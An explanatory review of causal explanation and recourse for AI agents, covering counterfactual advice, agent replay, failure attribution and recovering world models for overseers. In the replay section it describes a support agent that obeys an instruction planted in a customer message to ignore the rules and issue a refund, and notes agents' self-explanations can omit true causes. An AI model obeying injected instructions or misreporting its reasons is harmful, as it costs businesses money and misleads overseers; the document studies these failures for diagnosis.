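To show this, they construct a case with a hidden trait, autonomy, spread evenly between 0 and 1. People without a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.55, and people with one if it is above 0.45. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among people without a degree, only the qualified are. Half of all applicants have a degree, and the company accepts anyone whose chance of being qualified is at least 50%. It therefore rejects only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less.

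Suppose these people all earn degrees. On paper, they now look like the existing degree holders, 55% of whom are qualified. But a degree makes a difference only to those with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55, so just 18% of them become qualified. If the company retrains its model on 1,000 records, 200 of them from people who followed the advice, the records of people with degrees look like this:

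| | Number with degrees | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Original applicants | 400 | 220 |
| People who followed the advice | 200 | 36 |
| Total | 600 | 256 (43%) |

The new model rejects everyone with a degree, including people who had one all along. A method with the full SCM would have calculated the 18% in advance and, at any high confidence threshold, would not have recommended the degree. A method with only the causal graph would have estimated 55%.

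König and colleagues identify conditions that rule out this kind of failure. Advice to act only on causes remains valid if the hidden factors are independent from one application to the next, as when a patient's mood depends on the day's weather. It also holds for some common kinds of equation, including those in which hidden factors add to the effects of the known causes.

They then tested the methods on five artificial datasets and one from a college, where the model predicted students' first-year grades. The college model was retrained on data in which one-third came from people who had followed the advice. Its acceptance rate for such people then fell by 81 percentage points for nearest counterfactuals and by 79 to 81 points for causal recourse, but didn't fall for improvement-focused recourse. On the artificial data, the rates fell by 1 to 98 points for the first two methods and again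 didn't fall for improvement-focused recourse. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the experiments show how badly advice can fail but not how often it would fail in practice.

These experiments retrained the model only once. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*, study what happens when a lender gives advice, people follow it, the lender retrains, and the cycle repeats. Their method chooses the action that raises a person's predicted score the most after subtracting its cost. For a model that adds up weighted inputs, this action is

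a = (κ / 2) × C⁻¹ × G × w

Here w contains the model's weights, C contains the costs of changing each input, and κ sets how much a person can change the inputs overall. The matrix G adds up the effects of each input along every causal path. In the loan example, the model's weights are 1 for salary and 5 for balance, but G × w gives 2.5 for salary, because each extra dollar of salary also adds 30 cents to the balance. Advice that ignored this effect would direct too little effort to salary.

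A model is stable if retraining it on people's responses gives back the same model. Avasarala and colleagues looked for stable models in an artificial loan dataset with seven variables and in data on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan. With the Taiwanese data, complete retraining in each round converged within a few rounds at every value of κ they tried. With the artificial data, it converged when κ was small but not when κ was 5, 10 or 15. Adjusting the model slightly in each round made steady progress on both datasets. Their theory guarantees convergence only for κ below about 0.00000001, so we can learn little from it about the conditions they tested.

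The stable models predicted better than a model that ignored how people respond, and the advantage grew with κ. This helps lenders, but the comparison measures prediction error, not how many people became better borrowers. The Taiwanese data also can't show how real clients would have repaid after following the advice, so those outcomes came from a fitted model. The method also needs a causal model from the start.

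Real improvement doesn't guarantee success either. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) points out that the threshold may move if the model controls access to something scarce. If a college has 100 places and every rejected applicant becomes better qualified, the college can still admit only 100.

### Recourse for an agent's overseer

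People who supervise an agent similarly ask what smallest change to its situation or instructions would have led it to act differently. The answer can help them correct the agent, but the distinction between improvement and gaming applies here too.

Suppose the blood-pressure agent raises its recommended dose by 0.2 units for each point of pressure. A patient on 10 units has a reading of 140, and the agent recommends another 10 units. The doctor believes that 15 would be right. The nearest counterfactual that produces this dose is a reading of 165, so the doctor could get it by entering that number. But if the patient's pressure then fell to 130, the records would show a drop of 35 points instead of 10. Retraining the agent on such records would make it greatly overestimate the drug's effect. Lowering the agent's target for this patient's blood pressure could produce the same dose and keep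 the records accurate.

The doctor can still learn something true about the agent's rule from the false reading. König and colleagues (2021) distinguish explanations for auditing a model, which must be faithful to the model, from advice on what to do, which must be faithful to the world. Their example is an insurer whose model assigns minivans a lower risk because careful drivers tend to buy them. An auditor should learn that the model relies on the type of car, but a reckless driver won't become safer by buying a minivan. An overseer often needs both, the first to find the fault in an agent's rule and the second to decide what to change.

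Changing an instruction can change other things too, much as changing a salary does. Suppose a software agent that books travel is told to keep costs down and buys a ticket its user can't refund. An overseer might look for the smallest change at the moment of purchase that would have led to a better choice, holding the list of flights fixed. But if the agent searched only for the cheapest fares, the list may contain no refundable tickets, and no change at that point would have helped. Telling the agent at the outset to prefer refundable tickets would have changed the search, and therefore the list. To discover this, the overseer could build a causal model of how instructions affect searches, or simply run the agent again with the new instruction.

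## The case for rerunning the agent instead of modelling its world

People who can rerun an agent can answer many what-if questions by experiment. For example, the overseer of the booking agent can change the agent's instruction and see which ticket it buys, without a graph of how instructions affect searches. If a computer can simulate the world an agent acts in, such as road traffic, the agent's overseer can change that world as well.

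*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives three reasons to prefer rerunning the agent to building a structural causal model. A model that includes every relevant state, action and reward is hard to keep readable. It may also become too large to use. And when several agents respond to one another, researchers may have to keep rebuilding the model as the situation changes. A simulator also contains assumptions about how the world works, but nobody has to draw them as a graph.

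### Many versions of the same drive

Their method, CEMA (Causal Explanations in Multi-Agent systems), explains the actions of a self-driving car. In one example, the car changes lanes after another vehicle cuts in front of it and slows down, and a passenger asks why. CEMA works in three steps.

1. It goes back to a moment before the lane change.
2. It simulates the traffic from that moment 100 times. The other vehicles' destinations and routes vary, and the car responds to them.
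3. It measures how closely each feature of the traffic goes with the lane change across the 100 simulations.

For the last step, CEMA records whether the car changed lanes in each simulation, along with yes-or-no facts such as whether the other vehicle slowed down. It then fits a logistic regression that predicts the lane change from these facts, and ranks the causes by their weights. This method follows a psychological theory that people judge causes by imagining alternatives close to what happened and noticing what varies with the outcome.

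CEMA also compares the car's average rewards with and without the lane change to find the purpose of the action. The largest difference is in the time needed to reach the destination. CEMA therefore tells the passenger that changing lanes saves time and, when asked a further question, that this is because the other vehicle will be slower.

A car that changed lanes at random would still get the first explanation, since changing lanes would still save time. But its lane changes would not depend on what the other vehicle had done, so it would not get the second explanation. In this respect, rerunning the agent has an advantage over the hand-drawn graph for StarCraft, which gives the same reasons for any policy.

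The simulations have to be varied enough to reveal a cause. If the car's prediction system gives one of another vehicle's three possible routes a probability of 1, no simulation will include the other two. The researchers therefore add 0.1 to each probability and rescale them to sum to 1, which changes 1, 0 and 0 to about 0.85, 0.08 and 0.08.

In four traffic scenarios, the causes CEMA identified agreed with expert explanations. It still found the main causes when the researchers increased the number of vehicles in one scenario to 20, which produced 180 features. Less accurate predictions of other vehicles' behaviour had little effect on the ranking of causes. However, the researchers simulated the car with its own planning system, so these tests don't show how well CEMA would work with an imperfect copy of the agent.

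The ranking also relies on correlations, although they come from simulations. A vehicle that is about to turn right usually slows down. Even if the car responds only to the other vehicle slowing down, its lane changes will be correlated with right turns across the simulations, and the regression may partly attribute the lane changes to the turns. A more direct test would change one vehicle's action and leave the rest unchanged.

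Howard, Hawes and Kunze (2025) run this kind of test on recorded traffic in *Generating Causal Explanations of Vehicular Agent Behavioural Interactions with Learnt Reward Profiles*. They simulate one world in which a vehicle acts as it did and another in which it doesn't, and check whether a second driver's best plan changes. Nobody can rerun a human driver, so they use the driver's actual choice to estimate how much the driver cared about things like speed and distance. Their simulator is a structural causal model, with equations for the vehicles' movements, controls and plans, so rerunning an agent and modelling its world can be the same thing.

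### Letting a language model choose the tests

*Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a method in which a language model selects what to change in a driving simulation. The model receives a description of the traffic and a user's question, sends a command to the simulator, receives the result and drafts an explanation. It can repeat this for up to ten rounds.

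There are four commands. "Add" puts a new vehicle on the road, and "remove" takes one away. "Whatif" makes a vehicle carry out a chosen manoeuvre from a given time. "What" looks up what a vehicle was doing at a given time. In the main example, a user asks why vehicle 0 changed lanes to the left.

| Command | Result | The language model's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| what(1, 40) | At time 40, vehicle 1 was changing lanes to the right | Vehicle 1 was merging into vehicle 0's lane |
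| remove(1) | Vehicle 0 stays in its lane | The lane change was a response to vehicle 1 |
| whatif(0, [follow-lane], 40) | Both vehicles continue in the same lane | Staying in the lane reduces safety, distance and efficiency |
| what(2, 60) | At time 60, vehicle 2 was giving way | Vehicle 2 had no influence |

The final explanation is that vehicle 1's lane change blocked vehicle 0's path and slowed it down. "Remove" and "whatif" provide the causal evidence for this. The conclusion about vehicle 2 has weaker support, because the language model only looked up what that vehicle was doing and didn't test its influence by removing it.

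In a similar case without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly concluded that vehicle 1 had created space by changing lanes, when vehicle 1 had cut in front. With the simulator, GPT-4.1 identified the conflict between the two vehicles.

The method can still miss a cause that the language model doesn't test. In two scenarios, another driver behaved irrationally. The language models assumed that everyone followed the rules of the road, so they never forced a vehicle to break them and mostly left the irrational behaviour out of their explanations. They also had trouble with vehicles hidden from the car's view, even though their instructions mentioned this possibility.

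### Choosing one step again

Agents built on language models are easier to rerun than cars in one way. At each step, the model reads the history of messages and tool results and produces the next action, so a developer who has saved this history can give it to the same model again. The model's choices are partly random, so the same history can lead to different actions.

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses this to explain why a customer-support agent wrongly issued a refund. A customer's message contains an instruction to ignore the rules and refund the full amount. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Issuing the refund moved the money, but the agent had made the decision one step earlier.

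To test a step, the method keeps everything before it unchanged, lets the agent choose that step again and runs the agent to the end. It does this many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with the outcome of the original run. Suppose the agent gives in to such a message 60% of the time, and always issues a refund once it has decided to.

| Step chosen again | Reruns that end in a refund | Difference from the original run |
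|---|---|---|
| Looking up the order | 60% | 40 points |
| Deciding to refund | 60% | 40 points |
| Issuing the refund | 100% | 0 points |
| Writing the confirmation | 100% | 0 points |

Looking up the order seems to matter as much as the decision, because rerunning from the lookup also gives the agent a new chance to decide. The size of the effect therefore can't identify the cause. Shah's rule is to pick the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Here that step is the decision, after which choosing again can no longer save the run.

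However, the last chance to save a run may come after the mistake. If the agent made a final check that caught 5% of wrong refunds, the rule would pick the check, provided there were enough reruns to detect such a small effect. With fewer reruns, it would pick the refund decision. The step it picks can therefore depend on how much computing power the developer has available.

The developer also learns nothing from having the agent choose a step again if it gives in to these messages every time, because every rerun ends in a refund. The developer would have to change the message instead. Shah's method allows this too, as well as forcing a particular action, replacing a tool's result or switching to another language model partway through.

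Some runs fail only if the agent gets two steps wrong. Suppose it gets each one wrong 30% of the time. A fresh run then fails 9% of the time, so the two mistakes together account for 0.91 of the recorded failure. If the agent redoes one step while the other mistake stays in place, the chance of failure falls from 1 to 0.3. Each step therefore appears to account for 0.7, and the sum, 1.4, is more than the 0.91 they account for together. Shapley values divide the 0.91 equally, giving 0.455 to each step. In a simulation of this kind, Shah's method estimated 0.44 and 0.45, and about zero for an irrelevant third step.

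Shah tested the method only on small artificial models with known causes. The tests show that the calculations work, but not that the method finds the right step when a real agent fails.

### Reading the transcript instead

Asking another language model to read the transcript and identify which step went wrong takes less compute than rerunning the agent. Who&When, a 2025 benchmark, tests how well this works on 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. Annotators marked the decisive error in each run, the earliest action whose correction would have reversed the failure. According to Shah, the best method at the time found the right step only about 14% of the time. Shah did not test Causal Agent Replay on this benchmark, so the figure doesn't show that replay would do better.

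Scores have risen since then. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original scores on the benchmark's two sets of runs as 25.5% and 8.8%. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) reported 53.2% on the first set, where runs average about nine steps, and 24.1% on the second, where they average about 52. These were the highest scores among the six methods it compared.

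Their method has a language model draw a graph of how the steps depend on one another and then predict the effect of correcting each suspect step, but it never carries out the corrections. The method also uses the correct answer to the task, which, as *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, is often unavailable when real systems fail.

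A high score on a benchmark of this kind may be weak evidence that a method can locate errors. In the agent failures that Naagarajan and Streif studied, a rule that always picks the last step matches the labels 67% to 96% of the time. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) describes runs with planted errors in which the agent writes no reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step with any reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

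Many failures may not have a decisive step. Naagarajan and Streif looked for an action after which the task became impossible, and replay confirmed one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. In the 66 confirmed cases, always picking the last step did little better than chance.

Transcripts are still useful for a first diagnosis. *VERSE* (2026) reports that reading them identifies the kind of failure far more reliably than the step where it happened. A developer could use the transcript to choose what to test, then rerun the agent to test it.

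### Checking a repair by running it

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested language models in a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. They collected 62 failed runs from the agents' repeated mistakes. A language model read each run and proposed one replacement action at one step. The researchers restored the office to that step, carried out the new action and let the original agent continue five times. As a control, they also replayed the agent's own action five times from the same point and subtracted its success rate from that of the replacement.

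An agent can succeed on a second try by luck. When the researchers replayed a randomly chosen step unchanged, the agent went on to succeed 27.7% of the time. Without this placebo comparison, a useless diagnosis could have received credit for those successes.

In one run, the agent handled a customer's late deliveries but sent an incomplete email. Seven language models each proposed a better email at step 43, and all five reruns of each proposal succeeded, compared with one in five with the original email. Another model proposed changing a refund amount at step 42. None of the reruns with that change succeeded, whereas three out of five did with the original amount.

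The best of the 13 language models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points on average, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. Five of the 62 failures persisted with every model. Some failures involve several independent mistakes, which a single new action can't correct.

A repair can succeed without being made where the failure began. If the agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a reviewer could make it read the policy or correct the amount. Either repair helps this customer, but only the first shows the developer why the agent chose the wrong amount.

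Explaining a failure afterwards is also different from preventing it. Canale and Soulis had some of the models watch runs as they unfolded and intervene at most once, without knowing whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it reviewed finished runs but by only 30.6 points when it intervened live. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear difference.

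Replay has also repaired failures outside this shop, in an agent that answered questions about proteins. In *Tracing the Cascade*, Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026) replaced false claims in the agent's reasoning with corrections from the scientific literature and reran it from there, which fixed 65 of 141 failures. They tried different corrections until one worked or they reached a limit, and counted a single success as proof of the cause, so some of the 65 may have been luck.

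These tests need a failure to repair, but people also ask why an agent refused a request or did something ordinary. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) collects more than 1,300 runs, including refusals and successful actions, and labels the main cause in each. One method it tests removes one part of the agent's history at a time and measures the effect on the action. A language model assigned the labels, with human review, so they are still judgements about causes rather than experimental results.

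### Asking the agent

Language-model agents can also explain their own actions, either in the reasoning they write before acting or in reply to a question. But the model generates these explanations too, and they may leave out what caused the action.

The support agent might write that it issued the refund because the order was late, even though it would have refused if the customer's message hadn't contained the instruction. Feng and colleagues found that agents working on scientific questions often reached correct answers through flawed reasoning, so their answers may not always have depended on the steps they wrote down.

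An agent's account is still a useful hypothesis. If the support agent attributes its refund to a late delivery, a developer can change the delivery date in the records and run the agent again. If the agent still issues the refund, the refund didn't depend on the delay. Reruns can also reveal influences that nobody would notice in a transcript. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning and presented the same words as coming from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when it appeared as their own reasoning.

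### Returning to the same moment

A rerun can explain the original run only if it starts from the same situation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how easily a restored run can diverge from the original. They saved 24 moments in simulated tasks where tools sometimes failed at random, restored each one and continued with a fixed set of actions. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

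The saved files had left out the position in the random number sequence, so the tools failed at different points. Once the researchers saved it too, every copy matched the original. A developer who had only compared the copies with one another would have missed the problem. The tasks' final results were the same either way, and the experiment used no language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would change a real agent's behaviour.

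These random numbers are background factors in the sense of a structural causal model. Restoring them and changing one action shows what would have happened in this run. Drawing new ones, as Causal Agent Replay does, shows how often the agent would fail from this point. Restoring them comes closer to answering a developer's question about a particular failure, but it is hard to do with language models. Once a changed action leads to different text, the old random numbers no longer correspond to the same choices. Models hosted on shared servers can also give different replies to identical input, even on the least random setting.

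Real software can also make a rerun differ from the original. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) replayed 94 runs of agents fixing bugs in existing programs, and 70 replayed exactly. The other 24 printed output that changed each time, such as random tokens. The researchers dropped these runs because continuing from a different state would have tested a different history.

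Editing only the agent's history can also create an impossible situation. Suppose an agent deletes a file by mistake, and a developer removes the deletion from its history to see whether it would otherwise have finished the task. If the file is still missing, the agent's history doesn't match its world. The developer also has to restore the file, or rerun the agent from a point before the deletion.

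### Where rerunning stops

Many of an agent's actions affect people or systems outside the computer. A developer can't undo a sent email or a payment before each rerun, so Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, add that outside services may change between runs and that a text record doesn't capture a system's full state.

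Compute is another limit. The failed runs in Canale and Soulis's shop had 66 steps on average. Choosing each step again 20 times would take 1,320 partial reruns to explain one failure, and Shapley values also require testing combinations of steps. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) says that full reruns are hard to interpret, because later steps may change for reasons unrelated to the test. More reruns average out this variation but take more compute.

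The most fundamental limit of rerunning the agent is that it doesn't show how the world outside the agent would respond. To learn what a different dose would have done, a hospital must simulate the patient as well as rerun the blood-pressure agent. If the simulator's developers mistook a sign of severe illness for an effect of the drug, every rerun would repeat the mistake, so consistent results would not reveal it.

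## How much of the causal model can be known

To simulate its patients or build a causal model of them, a hospital has to know how they respond to a drug. Someone explaining only the agent's decision rule doesn't need to know this, because they can run the rule on any input. How far people should trust answers about consequences therefore depends on how much anyone can learn about the agent's world.

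Causal knowledge has three levels, from weakest to strongest: the graph, the effects of interventions, and the full equations together with the background factors of a particular case. The level required depends on the question about the agent, and some questions require no causal knowledge.

| Question about the blood-pressure agent | Knowledge it requires |
|---|---|
| Which inputs led the software to recommend 10 units? | The policy alone |
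| Through what chain of effects could the dose prevent strokes? | The graph |
| What would happen to patients in general on 15 units? | The effects of interventions |
| What would 15 units have done for this patient last month? | The equations and this patient's background factors |
| What could this patient change to get a lower dose next month? | The equations, the background factors and how these may change by then |

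Finding the actual causes of a single event also requires the causal model's equations. Nashed and colleagues had these equations because they modelled a planner's own calculation, but nobody has them for a patient's body.

If the graph is right and there are no hidden common causes, researchers can work out the effects of interventions from ordinary records. They estimate how each variable depends on its direct causes, fix the variable that someone sets from outside at its new value, and recalculate the rest. If the records lack a common cause, as the clinic's records lack severity, this calculation can go wrong. The hospital may then need an experiment, though even a perfect one doesn't reveal the full equations.

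### Two models that no experiment can tell apart

Plečko and colleagues illustrate this with two small models. X records whether an applicant has taken a course on managing money, and W is the applicant's credit score, which must reach 1 for a loan. The background factor U stands for everything else about the applicant. It follows a standard normal distribution, so it is as likely to be positive as negative.

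| | Score without the course (X = 0) | Score with the course (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| First model | U | 1 + U |
| Second model | U | 1 − U |

Since U and −U have the same distribution, the two models produce identical records. They also produce identical trial results, in which half the people who take the course reach a score of 1.

One applicant hasn't taken the course and has a score of −0.5, so U is −0.5 in both models. With the course, the score would be 0.5 in the first model and 1.5 in the second, so the lender would refuse the loan under the first model and approve it under the second. For an applicant who starts at 0.5, the lender would approve the loan under the first model and refuse it under the second.

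An adviser could reasonably dismiss the second model as far-fetched, because in it the course helps the weakest applicants most and harms the strongest. But the adviser would be relying on a judgement about how such courses work that no trial of this kind could confirm.

### Advice that will probably work

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that, if the variables a person changes affect other inputs, nobody can normally guarantee that the advice will work without knowing the true equations, however much data they have. Their proof uses two models that agree on every observation and experiment but predict different values for one person, 0 and K. K can be any whole number, so there is no limit to how wrong a prediction could be. Even the true equations may not be enough, because the evidence can leave a person's background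 factors uncertain.

They propose two ways of giving advice that will probably work. Both assume a known graph without hidden common causes.

One method assumes that each variable is some function of its causes plus normally distributed noise. Instead of choosing a single function, it averages over many that fit the data, which gives a range of outcomes for the person. It then looks for the cheapest action that satisfies

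average score from the lender's model ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of that score

where 0.5 is the score needed for approval and γ sets the safety margin.

The other method assumes nothing about the form of the equations. It estimates how people similar to the applicant would fare on average if they all took the action, as does the version of improvement-focused recourse that needs only a graph. Because it can't distinguish between some individuals, it would estimate a 50% chance for both applicants in the course example.

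Karimi and colleagues tested these methods on artificial loan data with seven variables, including income, savings and education. They had written the equations that generated the data, so they could check whether each piece of advice would have worked. The table gives the share of people for whom the advice would have worked, with three types of lending model.

| Basis of the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Average cost with logistic regression |
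|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| One set of fitted linear equations | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| One set of fitted flexible equations | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Average over many sets of equations | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average over similar people | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

Advice based on one set of fitted equations calls for just enough change to reach approval under those equations, so a small error in them can make the advice fail. With logistic regression, averaging over many sets of equations avoided these failures but required 14% more change than the true equations would. Averaging over similar people required 50% more.

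The less demanding method relies on the assumption that noise simply adds to the other causes. In a separate test where this was false, it worked for 95% of people, while the group method, which averages over similar people, worked for everyone. An adviser can't fully test the assumption, so part of the extra effort the group method requires protects against the assumption being wrong.

### When the background factors change

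The methods that aim at an individual still treat the next attempt as a repeat of the last one with a single change. Plečko and colleagues argue that this is often unrealistic. In their example, a student's exam score is

score ← office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

where office hours is 1 if the student attended the teaching assistants' sessions and 0 otherwise. Ability, stress and sleep each follow a standard normal distribution, and a score of 1 is a pass. A student who didn't attend scores 0, fails and can retake the exam two weeks later.

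In the structural counterfactual, attending would raise the score to exactly 1 and the student would pass. By the second exam, however, only ability will be the same. The equation then gives these chances of passing:

| Second attempt | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Attends, with all background factors unchanged | 100% |
| Attends, with new levels of stress and sleep | 50% |
| Doesn't attend, with new levels of stress and sleep | 29% |
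| Attends, but students facing a retake have one unit more stress and one unit less sleep on average | 14% |

Under ordinary conditions, the advice raises the student's chance from 29% to 50%. That is worthwhile, but far from the guarantee that the structural counterfactual suggests.

To estimate such chances from real data, Plečko and colleagues compare people's ranks before and after they act. For example, a person who has more savings than 70% of people with the same income has a rank of 0.7. A number τ describes how the old and new ranks are related. If τ is 1, everyone keeps the same rank. If it is 0, the old rank gives no information about the new one, and if it is −1, the order reverses. The first model of the money course has τ = 1 and the second has τ = −1, which are the two extremes.

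Ordinary data include each person only once, so they can't be used to estimate τ. An adviser can only try several values of τ and see how much the chance of success changes. Plečko and colleagues therefore propose collecting "recourse data", which record the same people before and after they follow advice. Researchers can use these data to estimate τ and to test whether this way of relating the ranks fits.

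Recourse data can partly overcome the limits of a trial that records one outcome per person. If someone's background factors hardly change between attempts, the outcome of the second attempt is close to the counterfactual outcome. A lender could distinguish the two models by checking whether applicants with higher scores before the course still had higher scores after it.

If conditions change systematically, as they do for the stressed students, another version of the method learns directly from the pairs of results. In a linear model with enough data, using the first result to predict the second multiplies the unavoidable squared error by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the background factors on the two occasions. A correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the error.

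The researchers based their tests on records of 10,459 applicants for home-equity credit, but they had to simulate the second attempts. With 500 simulated pairs, they could often detect that the assumed relation between ranks was wrong. A real lender would have a further difficulty, because only refused applicants try again, and only some of them follow the advice. The method can correct for recorded differences, but if unusually determined people are more likely to follow the advice and nobody records determination, the advice will look better than it is.

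### Where the graph comes from

These recourse methods all start from a graph, which usually comes from an expert. For the credit data, Plečko and colleagues sorted ten variables into five groups and assumed that each group affects all the later ones. The length of a person's credit history is in the first group, and an outside estimate of lending risk is in the last. Including a doubtful arrow is often safer than leaving it out, because leaving it out assumes there is no effect, whereas the effect of an included arrow can be estimated from the data and may turn out to be close to zero.

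This safeguard fails if there is a hidden common cause. The applicant in the earlier example has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000, and needs a weighted total of $225,000. Suppose people from wealthy families have higher salaries and higher balances, but a raise doesn't lead anyone to save more. In a model with an arrow from salary to balance, the whole correlation would count as an effect of salary, and the recommendation based on it would be a raise to $85,000. The applicant's balance would stay the same, the total would be $210,000, and the bank would refuse the loan again.

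If advisers know which relationships have hidden common causes, they can limit their recommendations to actions whose effects they can still work out. Karimi and colleagues also suggest calculating bounds on the effects, much as Lally and colleagues do for past actions. Neither method helps if nobody suspects that a hidden common cause exists.

Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data. Some check whether past values of one variable help predict another. Others look for variables that become independent once a third is held fixed, or examine how random variation in one variable carries over to others.

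*Causal Discovery and Inference for Autonomous-Agent Interactions* (Howard, 2025) tested ten such algorithms on road traffic. In each scene, one car follows another and the other traffic affects neither, so the correct graph has a single link. The table shows the best average F1 score on each dataset. An F1 score is 1 if an algorithm finds every true link and no false ones, and 0 if it finds no true links.

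| Data | Best algorithm | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated traffic | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| Streets in Palo Alto, California | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| German motorways | 0.20 | 0.11 |

One of the two algorithms that scored 0.96 on simulated traffic scored 0.01 on the motorways with the same settings. The motorway test was lenient in that it ignored the direction of the links. The Palo Alto scores may be too high, because Howard hand-picked scenes with clear reactions.

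Howard attributes the failures mainly to real drivers seldom reacting to one another during a short recording and to their reaction times varying. The simulated scenes, by contrast, lasted about a minute and contained 12 reactions, each with the same half-second delay. *Evaluating Temporal Observation-Based Causal Discovery Techniques Applied to Road Driver Behaviour* (2023), an earlier version of the benchmark, points out that even an algorithm designed for changing conditions can't represent a reversal in the direction of influence between two drivers. City streets add hidden common causes, since two cars that brake for the same red light can look as if one made the other brake.

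Howard got much better results on the motorways with SimCARSv1, which simulates a scene with and without each driver's action. If the second driver had to brake to avoid a crash, but only because the first driver had braked, the system records a link. Its best version had an F1 score of 0.84. The result depends on knowledge that the other algorithms lacked, namely how cars move and that drivers try not to crash. Howard accepts that the links aren't strictly causal, because the system sets the second driver's action from outside instead of modelling how the driver chooses it.

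An agent that acts in its environment produces better data than a camera above a road. But it produces little evidence about actions it rarely takes, which is why the StarCraft graph that Yu and colleagues learned is missing the arrow from workers to money.

Developers can also ask a language model to propose a graph. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) reviews how well such models recognise causes in written accounts. In tests, GPT models often reported causal links that didn't exist, perhaps because writers mention a causal link between two events more often than the lack of one. Qwen models often missed causes that the text gave enough evidence to infer. Models from several companies did well on short passages but much worse on long ones in which an event had several causes of different strengths.

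Much of this evidence dates from 2023 to 2025, so current models may do better. But the tests cover causal links that are stated or implied in a text, while the developer of a new agent may need to know about links that nobody has written about. A language model can suggest links for experts to consider or to test by experiment, but its confidence in a link isn't evidence that the link exists.

### Extracting a causal model from the agent

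Richens and Everitt (2024) argue in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must already have learned a causal model, which an overseer can recover from the agent's choices.

Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that performs well after a sufficiently wide range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model, however its developers built or trained it. One of their examples is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have all received a particular treatment. To keep judging risks well without retraining, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

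Their proof looks for the point at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent should flag the patients on a ward as high-risk if more than half of them are likely to have a disease. An overseer describes wards where a share q of the patients were exposed to an infection and the rest certainly don't have the disease. If the agent starts flagging patients when q reaches 0.625, then

0.625 × P(disease | do(exposure)) = 0.5

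so the probability that exposure leads to the disease is 0.8. Enough questions of this kind reveal the graph and the effects of every intervention. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the recovered model has small errors and may lack weak links.

The theorem requires an agent that can handle changes to any variable that matters to the outcome, including variables it can't observe. It also applies only to decisions that don't affect the agent's environment, which may include flagging a patient but not choosing a dose. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to decisions that do affect the environment, but they haven't proved it.

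Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that do change their environment. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each made up of a sequence of steps. The overseer gives the agent a goal that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice indicates which way is more likely to succeed, and many such choices together reveal the transition function. The error in each estimated probability is at most

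√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability, n is the longest sequence of steps the agent can handle, and δ is the largest share by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible agent's.

For an agent with n = 51 and δ = 0.2, the overseer could estimate a probability of 0.5 to within about 0.11. For a side effect that occurs 1% of the time, the possible error is about 2 percentage points, so the overseer could miss the side effect. In a test with 20 states and 5 actions, the recovered models became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer sequences, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

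The procedure needs only the agent's choices, so an overseer could use it on a company's agent without access to the agent's internal workings. The result would help answer what-if questions about future actions. It would not show what another action would have done in a particular past case, because many sets of equations fit the same transition function. Nor would it show the direction of causation between variables that change in the same step.

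The recovered model describes the environment, not necessarily what the agent relied on, so it doesn't explain why the agent acted as it did. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure would recover the agent's own model, including its mistakes, if the agent acted almost optimally according to that model. An overseer who wants to understand a mistake would have to assume that the agent did.

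The theorem also doesn't apply to many agents. The blood-pressure agent pursues one fixed goal, so an overseer can't give it new ones. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that considers only the immediate result of its actions may have no transition function to recover. The original proof also requires an agent that observes the full state of its environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the argument to agents that observe only part of it.

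Even if an agent meets the conditions, someone has to establish how capable it is before relying on the guarantee. Developers can do this in a simulator by comparing it with the best possible agent, but in a hospital that comparison would require much of the causal knowledge they hoped to extract from the agent.

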